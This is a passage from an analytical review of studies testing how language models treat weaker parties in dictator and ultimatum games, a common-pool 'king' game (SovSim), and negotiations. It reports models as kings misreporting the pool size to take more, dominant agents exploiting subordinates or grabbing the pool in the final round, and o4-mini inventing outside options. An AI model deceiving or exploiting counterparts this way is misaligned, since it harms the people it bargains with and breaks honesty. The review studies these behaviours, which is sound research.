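A general push towards bigger numbers would have the same effect. The researchers checked for this by steering the model while it answered three short numerical puzzles, and its answers hardly changed. This is some evidence against a general push, but puzzles have right answers, which are probably harder to shift than a free choice of how much to give.

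### Giving the recipient a veto

If a model is generous only because the other side might refuse, it should give more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. People give about 12 to 16 percentage points more in the ultimatum game.

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to propose splits of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 in an ultimatum game. They also asked each model for the smallest share it would accept as a responder. The table gives averages across all their versions of the game.

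| Model | Share offered | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Human proposers offer a little over 40% of the money. GPT-5 mini comes close to what theory predicts for purely selfish players, while two of the smaller models offer more than half. The generous models' written explanations often treated rejection as the main danger. Mistral's, for example, advised offering $9 of $10 to make acceptance more likely. Half would almost certainly have been accepted, so this is poor strategy, but it is a response to the veto rather than altruism.

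The best way to measure the difference between the two games is to test the same models on both with similar prompts, and Wang and colleagues come close to doing this. In the dictator game, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 7B all gave more than people did. In the ultimatum game, only Qwen offered significantly more than people. This suggests that the recipient's veto makes less difference to GPT-4o and DeepSeek than it does to people, mainly because these models are already generous without it.

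However, a small difference between a model's dictator and ultimatum offers doesn't always mean that the model is fair. Gemma 3 gave nothing in Cook and colleagues' dictator game. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, it advised a person on an ultimatum offer to another person and suggested only about 3% on average. If a model predicts that responders will accept any offer, their power to refuse gives it no reason to offer more.

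Cook and colleagues also tested what they call the pie game, which gives the recipient a stronger form of power. The proposer divides the money into two shares, and the recipient chooses which one to take. A selfish proposer should split the money equally, since a selfish recipient will take the larger share. The table shows approximate offers calculated from the study's regression estimates. In the "advising" columns, the model advised the proposer, called Player A, and in the "playing" column it took that role.

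| Model | Advising, recipient powerless | Playing, recipient powerless | Advising, recipient picks a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 52% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 50% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 50% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 53% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 50% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 50% |

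OLMo 2 and Phi 4 split the money roughly equally whether or not the recipient had power. Mistral Small 3.1, as an adviser, recommended giving 1% to a powerless recipient and 60% to one who could choose. If the benchmark is an equal split, this advice meets both parts of the working definition of exploitation, because the powerless recipient gets far less than half and only the recipient's power changed between the two cases.

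None of these studies weakens the veto by degrees, as Suleiman did with human players.

### Advising a client makes some models less generous

The table also shows that the model's role can matter as much as the recipient's power. Both versions of Mistral Small gave about half when they played Player A, but almost nothing when they advised Player A. When the prompt addressed them as participants, they gave about 16% and 29%. Llama 4 Scout gave around 45% as a player and 1% as an adviser.

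Araujo and Uhlig found a similar pattern in four of their six models. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% of the money when it played for itself against another AI, but recommended offering only 20% when it advised a person. GPT-5 mini offered a human responder about 18% when it played for itself, and recommended less than 4% when it advised a person.

The 92% figure may partly reflect a misunderstanding. The prompt asked the model to "distribute" $10 between two players, but the answer form used "distribute" to mean only the other player's share, so a confused model might have entered the whole $10. Misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation, though, because the prompts for advisers used the same word and form and drew much lower offers.

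Advice to make lower offers wasn't always good. The DeepSeek model recommended offering other AI systems about 10%, which was below its own stated minimum for offers from a person. If the other AI had been a copy of the model, it would have rejected the offer, and the person following the advice would have received nothing.

These results matter because models in real transactions usually act for a client. A model that shares equally when the money is nominally its own may not do so with a client's money. Whether it should share a client's money equally depends partly on what clients want.

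### Models often accept unfair offers

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that models, like people, reject low offers unless told to act as purely rational maximisers. But GPT-4o was willing to accept $1 out of $100 in all of Wang and colleagues' 100 runs, and GPT-5 mini's minimum was close to zero.

GPT-4o's choices also don't fit Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. Giving away half as a dictator implies a β (the weight on being ahead) of at least 0.5, but accepting 1% as a responder implies an α (the weight on being behind) of no more than about 0.01. A model like this would be easy to exploit, since it accepts even the most unequal offers when it could veto them.

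### Are the models reciting a famous experiment?

Dictator and ultimatum games appear in many textbooks and papers, so models have almost certainly seen them in training. A model that splits the money equally might therefore be repeating an answer it learned, which would be poor evidence of how it would treat a weak party in an unfamiliar situation.

Some of the models' explanations support this objection. In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Gemma 3 justified a tiny offer by writing "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing." But the dictator in this game kept everything if the recipient refused, so neither model needed its offer to be accepted. Both gave reasons that apply to the ultimatum game. *Sparks of Rationality* also suggests that models may reproduce human-like emotional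 effects in the ultimatum game because so much has been written about it.

However, Araujo and Uhlig read the explanations in their study and concluded that copying published results played little or no role. The numbers give this some support. A model that copied the human average would give about 28% as a dictator, and one that copied the theoretical prediction would give nothing. Gemma 3 matches the theory, but most models match neither. Those models could still be repeating the norm that equal shares are fair, which is common far beyond economics. If so, the habit could carry over to real transactions that the model treats as occasions for sharing.

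In *Benevolent Dictators?*, models still typically chose an equal split when water or rice replaced dollars, so that choice doesn't depend on a prompt about money. But when Cook and colleagues disguised the social context, for example by presenting the choice as a currency exchange, the models acted more in their own interest. They may no longer have recognised the experiment, or they may no longer have recognised that another person would lose out. The second possibility is more worrying in practice, because a purchase order or a price quote doesn't usually look like a question about fairness.

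Changing the payoffs makes the test harder, because giving half is no longer fair. In one version of the game in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, each dollar the model gives up is worth only 25 cents to the recipient. The model has to give up $80 of its $100 for both players to end up with the same amount, $20. If it gives up half by default, it keeps $50 and the recipient gets $12.50. In another version, each dollar is worth $4 to the recipient, so the model has to give up only $20 to make the outcome equal.

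If each dollar is worth m dollars to the recipient, giving one up costs the dictator $1 and narrows the gap between their payoffs by 1 + m dollars. Fehr and Schmidt's function therefore predicts that the dictator will give only if β is above 1/(1 + m). That threshold is 0.8 when a dollar is worth 25 cents to the recipient and 0.2 when it is worth $4, so a player with a β of 0.5 would give nothing in the first case and $20 in the second.

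The steering vector moved the model's gifts in the expected directions in both versions, and the results were similar with multipliers of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 10. So the features behind giving aren't tied to the payoffs of the textbook game. But this doesn't show that the model worked out a new fair amount each time, since a gift can change in the right direction and still be the wrong amount.

Without steering, the model gave away 46.4% of the money in the ordinary dictator game but sent only 16.4% in the trust game, where every dollar sent tripled. Even if the other player returned nothing, the model would have needed to send 25% for the two to end up equal. The chance of getting money back should have made sending it more attractive. A stable concern for the other player's payoff can't easily explain this difference, but different habits for different games could.

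### What a profit goal would change

None of the dictator experiments gave the model a profit target or told it what the money was for, as a business usually would. The single word "selfish" cut Llama-3.1-8B's giving by more than half, so instructions clearly matter. An instruction to maximise a company's earnings might have a larger effect, especially on models that already become less generous when acting as advisers.

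One-shot games also give the model no chance to deceive, threaten or pressure the other player, because it only chooses a number. A model that splits the money equally in a dictator game could therefore still be ruthless in a longer negotiation.

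## Sharing a common resource under one dominant player

In the dictator game, a player loses nothing by keeping all the money, but someone who takes every fish from a shared lake also loses next year's catch. Even a selfish player therefore has a reason to hold back, so a powerful player that ruins a common-pool resource may have exploited the others or may simply have failed to think ahead.

### Bosses and kings in the laboratory

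Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, ran the human experiment that Borah later adapted for language models. They placed 280 students in 70 anonymous groups of four. Each group played once, so nobody had future income to protect.

Thirty-six of the groups started with a shared pool of $120. For every $3 that players took out, they gained $1, and the four then divided the remaining money equally. If nobody took anything, they earned $30 each. If they emptied the pool, they earned $40 between them. There were three versions:

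- In the symmetric version, four "citizens" chose at the same time, and each could take up to $30.
- In the boss version, three "workers" chose first. The boss saw their choices and then took up to $30.
- In the king version, three "peasants" chose first, each taking up to $30. The king could then take everything that remained.

Selfish players would empty the pool in all three versions, but the citizens earned well above the $40 minimum. Groups with a boss earned a little less, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Groups with a king earned significantly less than either, and came closest to a full "tragedy of the commons", in which users destroy nearly all the value of a shared resource.

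On average, each peasant left $13.41 of the $30 they could have taken. That made about $70 available to the king, who took about $48 of it. The average king therefore earned about $22 and the average peasant about $11. The game had only one round, so the king's choice can't have been short-sighted. Measured against equal earnings, kings exploited peasants, though less than a purely selfish king would have by taking the whole $70. Peasants also took more than citizens did, perhaps because they expected the king to take whatever they left.

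The other 34 groups played a game with the same possible payoffs, except that each player started with $10 of their own and could put money into a group fund, where it tripled. Kings could take from the fund, but they took much less than from the pool. On a common scale, where zero means taking $30 from the pool or adding nothing to the fund, kings took $18.16 in the pool game and $0.63 in the fund game. Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity, since money in the fund is a gift from the peasants, while money in the pool is only what they chose not to take. *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Cox, Ostrom and colleagues, 2012) reports that the two kinds of game were about equally efficient when players had equal power, and that unequal power reduced efficiency significantly more in the pool game.

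### How SovSim works

Borah's simulation, SovSim, turns the pool games into a game of up to 12 rounds. Its closest forerunner, GovSim, gave model agents equal rights over a shared resource such as a fishery, and few models managed to sustain it. Each round of SovSim has the same steps:

1. The agents take money in the same order and within the same limits as in the human games.
2. Each agent earns a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remains.
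3. The remaining money doubles, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends.

In the harshest version, each round begins with the king announcing the size of the pool, truthfully or not.

Borah tested eleven models, all now behind the leading ones, and ran each version five times per model. The temperature was zero, which makes a model choose its most likely words, so repeated runs can be nearly identical. Five models had the same survival time and total payoff in all five games with an ordinary king, so their five runs may provide little more evidence than one.

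The prompts give the agents no goal, such as maximising their earnings or preserving the pool. They include a formula for "Your Payoff This Month", which may draw a model's attention to the current round. The prompts that Borah prints also leave out the $12 collapse rule, so a king that leaves $6 in the pool has been given no reason to expect anything but $12 in the next round.

### The king's choice

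Suppose the pool is full and everyone takes $15. That leaves $60, so each agent earns

15/3 + 60/4 = $20

The $60 doubles to $120 and the next round can go the same way. Over 12 rounds, each agent would earn $240.

Suppose the peasants take $15 each and the king takes the remaining $75. The king earns 75/3 = $25 and each peasant earns $5. The pool is then empty, so the game ends. The king earns $5 more in the first round but gives up 11 further rounds worth $20 each.

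Each extra dollar the king takes earns it about 33 cents but reduces its share of the remainder by 25 cents, for a net gain of about 8 cents. Each peasant loses 25 cents. Together, the peasants lose nine times what the king gains, before counting any effect on later rounds.

Both readings of a grab are therefore possible, and its timing helps to tell them apart. An early grab meets the working definition of exploitation if the benchmark is an equal share, because the king used a power the peasants lacked. But it also leaves the king worse off, so it is weak evidence about what the model would do when exploitation is profitable. In the last round, the king has no future income to lose, and taking $75 instead of $15 earns him $5 at a cost of $15 to each peasant. A dominant agent can also profit by taking slightly more than its share every round, as long as the pool can recover.

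### Fewer pools survive as power grows

The table shows how many of each model's five pools lasted 12 rounds. The last two columns describe the ordinary king game, in which the king can't misreport the pool.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may misreport | Average rounds with an ordinary king | King's average share of what peasants left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 12.0 | 30% |
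| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 12.0 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11.4 | 26% |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7.2 | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 48% |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 96% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 100% |

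Of the 55 games played in each version, the pool survived in 52 among equals, 36 with a boss, 15 with a king and 7 with a king who could misreport. Borah compares each model with its own record among equals and reports average falls in survival of 34.5%, 72.7% and 87.3% respectively. For the six models in the main experiment (five from OpenAI, plus Llama), the falls were 53.3%, 76.7% and 86.7%. The five models added later had a much smaller fall with a boss, but not with a king who could misreport.

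Newer or larger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-4o survived every ordinary king game, while the later GPT-5 survived none. Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini and Gemma collapsed almost immediately under a king, and so did the larger Mistral Large 3.

As in the human experiment, a king did more damage than a boss. For the six main models, pools lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king. The rules differ only in the boss's $30 limit. The limit made the most difference for GPT-5, whose pools lasted all 12 rounds with a boss.

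The averages in the last column can hide what happened in each round. Llama's king took $60 of the $75 available in the first round and nothing in the second, which averages 40%. In the second round its peasants took $27 of the remaining $30, and the pool collapsed.

Survival is also a poor measure of restraint at the end of the game. Mistral's kings emptied the pool in the first round, and Borah counts this as surviving one round, so emptying it in round 12, the last round, counts as a complete success. Even equal players seem to have done this. In the symmetric game, Llama, Grok and Gemini each earned a group total of exactly $920, which matches eleven rounds at $80 and a final round at $40. Four agents earn $40 when each takes $30 and nothing remains. So last-round grabs don't require a dominant player, although only a dominant player can gain from everyone else's restraint by moving last.

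### Kings that take too much too early

GPT-4o mini is the best example of a short-sighted king. In one game, the peasants left $78 in the pool. In its written reasoning, the king calculated that it would earn $26 by taking $78, $25.75 by taking $75 and $25.50 by taking $72. It chose $72, which it described as leaving "a reasonable amount in the pool for regeneration". It gave up 50 cents that a purely greedy king would have taken, but the $6 it left was too little to save the pool.

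In a game where the king could misreport the pool, GPT-4o mini played the king and had $93 to take from. It mistakenly calculated its quarter share after the pool had doubled. It tried amounts from $90 down to $81 and stopped at $81, where it calculated a payoff of $33. If it had tried lower amounts and applied the pool's $120 maximum, the same faulty formula would have given its highest payoff, $41, for taking $33. That would have left $60, just enough for the pool to recover fully.

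GPT-4o mini could do the necessary calculations when they were tested separately. Borah gave the six main models four sets of 50 questions, each testing a different skill. GPT-4o mini got every question right on choosing a sustainable amount. All six models scored between 92% and 96% on choosing between taking a large amount immediately and following a sustainable plan that yielded more over several rounds, and all were nearly perfect at calculating the size of the next round's pool.

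Borah concludes that dominant agents' behaviour, rather than a failure of reasoning, causes the collapses. But the questions present both plans, while a king in the game has to think of the long-term plan itself, so a model that can recognise the better plan may still never look for it.

But short-sightedness alone can't explain everything. Taking an extra dollar gains either a citizen or a king about 8 cents in the current round, so a model that looked only one round ahead should take the maximum in either role. Yet GPT-4o mini's citizens kept all five pools going for 12 rounds. Its pools all collapsed when one agent became a boss, even though a boss has the same $30 limit as a citizen and differs only in moving last and seeing what the others took.

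One possible explanation is that a citizen can't calculate its exact payoff without knowing the others' choices, so it defaults to a fair share. The boss can calculate its payoff exactly. In one game, GPT-4o mini, playing the boss, compared a payoff of $20.25 for taking $27 with $20.50 for taking $30, and took $30. If this explanation is right, giving a model more information can make it less fair without changing its values.

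The word "king" doesn't seem to explain these results. Borah retested two models with "king" and "peasant" replaced by "Agent D" and "Agent A". GPT-4o mini's pools still collapsed in all five games, GPT-4o's still survived in all five, and the dominant agent took almost the same share as before. Raising the temperature also made little difference. GPT-4o mini never survived a king game, and GPT-4o survived at least four out of five.

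### Dominant agents that plan ahead

GPT-4o's kings held back for 11 rounds and then took most of the pool in round 12, when their average take rose to about $75 from about $15 the round before. GPT-4o's king explained that in the final month there was "no need to consider sustainability or regeneration". In the games where o3's pool survived, its kings also took their large share at the end.

These kings kept the pool healthy while it was useful to them, then took far more than an equal share once the peasants could no longer respond. They behaved like the students in the ultimatum experiments who made fair offers only to partners with a full veto. Their behavior suggests that models with better foresight would make fewer early grabs but might still take as much as they can at the end.

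Human kings took about $48 on average, which is $18.16 beyond the first $30. Borah misreads the $18.16 as the full amount and so considers GPT-4o's kings, who took $17.40 in round one, the closest to human kings. Kings played by four of the six models took much less than people did in the first round, between $13 and $29. Llama's kings took about a quarter more than people did and GPT-4o mini's about half more, not the three to four times as much that the $18.16 figure would imply.

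Round 12 is also a better comparison than the first round, because the people played only one round. GPT-4o's $75 in round 12 is well above the human average, although its peasants may have left more to take. An even closer comparison would use people who played repeatedly. Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024), in *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games*, found that unequal power reduced efficiency in repeated games too, especially when players took from a common stock. In that version, the players who moved first earned less than the powerful player who moved second.

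The clearest exploitation in SovSim occurs in games that count as successes. GPT-5's boss took about $30 in every round while its workers took about $9 each, which left $63, enough for the pool to recover fully. At those amounts, the boss earned $25.75 a round and each worker earned $18.75. If the boss had also taken $9, all four would have earned $24. Taking the larger share gained the boss $1.75 a round and cost each worker $5.25.

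GPT-5's agents earned equal amounts when they had equal power, so the boss's position caused the gap in earnings. With equal earnings as the benchmark, this gap meets both parts of the working definition, and it can't be the result of a planning error because the pool lasted. The DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemini bosses also took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in 85% to 98% of rounds, and all their pools survived.

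An o3 boss in the same position instead took $9, the same amount each of its three workers had taken. It wrote that taking the maximum would earn it only slightly more but "risks looking exploitative" and might lead the workers to take more later. Its restraint was at least partly strategic, but the workers still got a fair result.

Gemini's ordinary king game reversed the usual pattern. The peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, and the king took less than its share in about eleven rounds out of twelve. The pool survived because the king took little enough to offset the peasants' excess.

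### Misreporting the pool

When the king could announce a false amount for the pool, the six main models did so as king in 108 of 115 rounds. GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Llama misreported every time, o3 in 39 of 43 rounds and o4-mini in 3 of 6. Five of the six announced less than the true amount, which gives peasants a reason to take less and leave more for the king. GPT-4o mini announced more than the true amount, in one case $150, even though the pool can't exceed $120.

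These numbers measure only how readily models use permission to deceive. The deception was also easier to see through than it should have been, because the peasants' instructions describe the commons as a pool "valued at $120". A peasant could therefore already know the true value in the first round, and one of o3's peasants noticed this.

For the six main models, the option to misreport had no clear effect on how long pools lasted (3.8 rounds on average, compared with 4.5). But it raised the king's share of what the peasants left by about 9 percentage points and made earnings significantly less equal. Borah describes misreporting as a way to redistribute a collapsing pool.

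GPT-5 follows the expected pattern most closely. Its kings announced figures about $30 off. Its peasants took more than an equal share in 29% of their decisions, compared with 64% under an ordinary king, while the king's share of the remainder rose from 38% to 59%. These percentages are rough because each game has only a few rounds, but they are consistent with the king using the peasants' ignorance to take more.

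GPT-4o both exploited the peasants and planned poorly. In one game, as king, it announced a pool of $100 instead of the actual $120. The peasants took $9 each, and it took $60 of the remaining $93. Taking $33 would have let the pool recover completely. The additional $27 earned it $2.25 and reduced the next round's pool to $66.

Kings who misreported the pool didn't always take more from it. One o3 king announced $80 when the pool held $120, saw $60 left after the peasants' turn, and took nothing, so the pool returned to $120. Across its games, o3's kings took an average share of 21% when they could misreport the pool and 42% when they couldn't. A false low figure can protect a resource by discouraging others from using it. This is still deceptive, but we can't tell from the number of false announcements how many kings profited from them.

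### What the written reasoning reveals

Two people labelled Borah's samples of reasoning, and their labels agreed closely. They labelled a sample "prosocial" if it focused on joint outcomes or others' welfare, and "individualistic" if it focused on the agent's own payoff. Subordinates' reasoning was mostly more prosocial than dominant agents'.

The option to misreport made dominant agents' reasoning more individualistic. When GPT-4o played the king, the share of its reasoning samples that were prosocial fell from 90% to 50%, and o3's share fell from 78% to 14%. For GPT-5, the share was 80% when it played a boss, 25% when it played an ordinary king and 0% when it played a king who could misreport.

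This is weaker support for the exploitation reading than it first appears, because the annotators seem to have treated concern for the pool as concern for other people. A selfish king who plans ahead also wants a healthy pool, and would write much the same things about sustainability. GPT-5's boss took about $30 a round from workers who took $9, and 80% of its reasoning was still labeled prosocial. GPT-4o's king had the highest prosocial score in the ordinary king game, but ended those games by taking about $75.

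GPT-4o's peasants show a mismatch in the other direction. In the final round, they too wrote that their goal was to maximise that month's payoff, but they took more than an equal share in only 0.6% of their decisions across the game.

The samples are also small. Borah describes ten samples for each combination of model, game and role, but percentages such as 78% or 57% can't come from ten samples, and GPT-4o mini's ordinary kings made only five decisions in total. The labels are therefore better evidence of how far ahead a model planned than of whose interests it gave weight to.

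### Peasants who expect the worst

Some pools collapsed mainly because the subordinates didn't trust the king. In one game, o3's peasants all argued that each should take the full $30 because the king would almost certainly take whatever they left. One of o4-mini's peasants wrote that "backward induction predicts that everyone will grab the maximum each period". Backward induction means working out the last round first and reasoning back from it.

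Borah correctly calls this the rational answer to a single round, but it is the wrong answer to the game they were playing, even if everyone is selfish. If the pool is full in the second-to-last round, two peasants take $30 each, and the third takes nothing, $60 remains. The king can take it all and earn $20. If it leaves the $60, it earns $15 now and another $10 in the last round, when each of the four players takes $30 from a full pool. A selfish king would therefore leave the money, because $25 is more than $20.

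The third peasant would then earn $25 over the two rounds. If it had taken $30 like the others, only $30 would have remained, the king would have taken that, and the peasant would have earned $10. So taking the maximum isn't the peasant's best choice, because the king also has an interest in keeping the pool from running out.

Borah nevertheless attributes the collapses mainly to dominant agents, partly because pools collapsed sooner when the king took a larger share (a correlation of −0.86 across all eleven models). But some of this correlation comes from how share and survival are measured. A king that takes everything in round one ends the game, so its average share is 100% and the pool's survival time is one round.

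The first-round results for o3 suggest the opposite. Its peasants took about $20 each, while its kings took about $13, which is less than the $15 that each agent could sustainably take from a full pool. Since o3 played every role, the peasants were misjudging another copy of the same model.

Agents in SovSim couldn't make promises or punish anyone, so a king could signal good intentions only through what it took. One GPT-4o king took nothing in the first round, explaining that it wanted to encourage restraint. Its peasants took moderate amounts and the pool survived. People in the repeated experiment by Cox and colleagues also left or contributed more when others did. Punishment might not help models as much as it helps people, because in SanctSim, an earlier simulation that Borah cites, reasoning models tended to opt out of punishment that lowered their own payoff and let others bear the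 burden of cooperation.

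## Negotiations in which one side has worse alternatives or less information

The king in Borah's game could take what was left in the pool. But a negotiator with better alternatives or better information has to ask for more, refuse poor offers and wait in order to get a better price. If a model doesn't do this, the reason may be a preference for fairness or a lack of bargaining skill.

### A house sale with strong and weak sides

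Shah and colleagues used a house sale from an earlier experiment with people to test whether models respond to leverage. The seller could accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000, so an equal split means a price of $230,000. Four small OpenAI models, which OpenAI has since replaced, negotiated against copies of themselves.

The people in the earlier experiment settled at a median price of $230,000. When neither side had an advantage, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini settled at $225,000, which gives the buyer the entire surplus. The medians for o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano were $226,300 and $228,500. Some sellers revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions.

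The researchers then ran six scenarios. In four, one side was strong or weak and the other was neutral. In the other two, both sides were strong or both were weak. The table shows median prices for the four one-sided scenarios. If leverage matters, prices should be higher in the first two rows than in the last two.

| Scenario | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4o mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
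| Strong seller | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $226,300 |
| Weak buyer | $233,800 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $233,800 |
| Strong buyer | $230,000 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
| Weak seller | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |

Leverage made no difference to GPT-4.1 nano, whose buyers always paid their maximum, or to GPT-4o mini, whose sellers always accepted their minimum. With o4-mini, a strong buyer paid $8,700 more than a neutral buyer facing a strong seller, the opposite of the effect leverage should have. GPT-4.1 mini's weak buyers paid $3,800 more than its strong ones, so Shah and colleagues' conclusion that it also ignored leverage seems slightly too strong.

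Facts about the market affected the prices GPT-4.1 mini agreed to more than leverage did. The prices in the table come from negotiations in which the prompt described the house and listed recent nearby sales, including a slightly larger house that sold for $233,600. Without that information, GPT-4.1 mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios.

The models' behavior is partly consistent with bargaining theory. The stated price limits never change, so the Nash solution is $230,000 throughout. In Rubinstein's model, however, a buyer in a hurry pays more, and neither theory explains why a strong buyer would pay the maximum. Most model buyers opened at $225,000, but they may only have been following instructions, since the prompts for both strong and weak buyers name that figure as the "target price". Shah and colleagues interpret these opening offers as a failure to sense how much room there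 was to negotiate.

### Did models concede more when they were strong?

Shah and colleagues also measured how each side moved from its first offer to its last. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the offers:

y(x) = d + b tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the turn and y is the offer. The offer barely changes at first, then moves quickly, then levels off. It moves by 2b in total, and a sets how fast the change happens. The constant c sets when it happens, and d sets the price around which it is centred.

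They derive two measures from this curve. "Burstiness" is a × b, after rescaling, and gives the speed of concession at its fastest moment. "Rigidity" is the share of the negotiation that falls outside the fast part:

rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

where T is the number of turns. In a six-turn negotiation with a = 1, the fast part lasts 1.32 turns and rigidity is 0.78. Human buyers scored 0.39 on burstiness and 0.64 on rigidity. GPT-4.1 mini's buyers scored 0.18 and 0.008, which means that they gave ground slowly but almost continuously.

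Using these measures, the researchers concluded that models often conceded more when they were strong and less when they were weak. Their best example is o4-mini, whose buyers reached their highest burstiness (0.58) in the strong-buyer scenario. But burstiness measures how suddenly a side concedes, not how much. Both measures also rise with a, so one abrupt concession counts as both bursty and rigid. When GPT-4.1 nano negotiated without the house description, for example, it scored about 0.7 on both measures when weak and about 0.25 on both when strong. Negotiations lasted only five or six turns on average, so each curve fits four constants to very few offers. The final prices are better evidence. They show that models failed to benefit from strength, but not that strength made them more willing to concede.

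People never played the six scenarios, so we don't know how much leverage would have changed the prices they negotiated. In Lois and Riedl's experiment, people with a better outside option took only partial advantage of it. Some of the models bluffed about their leverage. According to Shah and colleagues, o4-mini invented an outside option 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people, even though it made little sensible use of the real options in its prompt.

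### Buyers with only one seller

A monopoly weakens buyers because they can't buy from another seller. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgoraBench, a test in which models buy and sell cameras, drones and other goods in nine market settings, including monopoly. The test scores the buyer from 0 to about 3. The score rises if the buyer pays well below its limit, brings the seller down from the opening price and gets the product it wanted. A negotiation without a deal scores 0.

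When the seller had a monopoly, the average score was lower than in similar markets without one, by about 0.10 with one product for sale and by 0.13 with several. Deal rates were lower by 3.3 and 8.8 percentage points, respectively. Oh and colleagues attribute these differences to the seller's greater leverage and report that monopoly consistently harms buyers.

The results by model are less consistent. With several products for sale, none of the three GPT models completed fewer deals under monopoly. The whole fall in the deal rate came from Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose rates fell by 27 and 23 percentage points. Failed deals score 0, so they also lower the average score. Dividing each model's score by its deal rate gives an approximate score per completed deal. Under monopoly, the average score per completed deal fell from 1.62 to 1.55 with one product but rose from 1.53 to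 1.57 with several.

Much of the harm therefore came from lost deals, which also cost the seller money. This is weak evidence that models exploit a monopoly, and all of it comes from models that their developers have since replaced. Although Oh and colleagues also tested newer models as buyers, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they compared market settings only for the older ones.

### Easy agreements with unequal gains

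A negotiation over several terms can create surplus as well as divide it. Suppose fast delivery is worth $10 to a buyer and costs the seller $4. If the seller adds it and raises the price by $7, both are $3 better off. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Chats to Markets* with AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks covering online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. Each side has private preferences about terms such as delivery time or lease length.

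The five models tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached agreement easily. They ran out of time in only 0.6% to 8.2% of tasks and usually finished within seven rounds. But their deals captured an average of only 57% to 67% of the available surplus.

Many of the more efficient deals were lopsided. About 21% of Claude's agreements came close to the maximum surplus, but only 8.5% also passed a fairness test. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 14.5% and 8.1%. The test requires the two sides' shares of the maximum surplus to multiply to at least 0.20, which is lenient, since a 72–28 split of the full surplus passes.

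Neither buyers nor sellers consistently scored higher. Gemini's buyers scored higher than its sellers (45.6 to 37.8), while Claude's sellers scored higher than its buyers (34.6 to 30.7). The gains were unequal, but nothing links the inequality to a particular weakness, so the deals meet only half of the working definition of exploitation. The side that gained less may simply have failed to ask for the terms it wanted most.

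### The side that knows less gets more

Game theory predicts that a seller who knows the most a buyer can pay will take most of the surplus if the buyer doesn't know the lowest price the seller can accept. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found the opposite.

The models bargained over ten cheap goods, such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller submitted a price and a message at the same time. As soon as the bid was at least as high as the asking price, they traded at the midpoint of the two. There were four conditions: both sides knew each other's price limits, only the seller knew the other's limit, only the buyer did, or neither did. A side that didn't know the other's limit knew the range it came from. Each of five models played itself in 80 trials per condition.

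The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus, counting failed deals as zero. Almost every trial ended in a deal.

| Model | Both know | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% | 40% |

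In every model, the uninformed side got more than half. An example with rice shows how this can happen. The seller's minimum lies between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's maximum between $2.10 and $3.00. Suppose the actual limits are $1.80 and $2.40. A buyer who knows this has little reason to bid below $1.80, but a buyer who knows only the range might open at $1.30. An informed seller should wait for the bids to rise, but the models acting as sellers lowered their prices instead.

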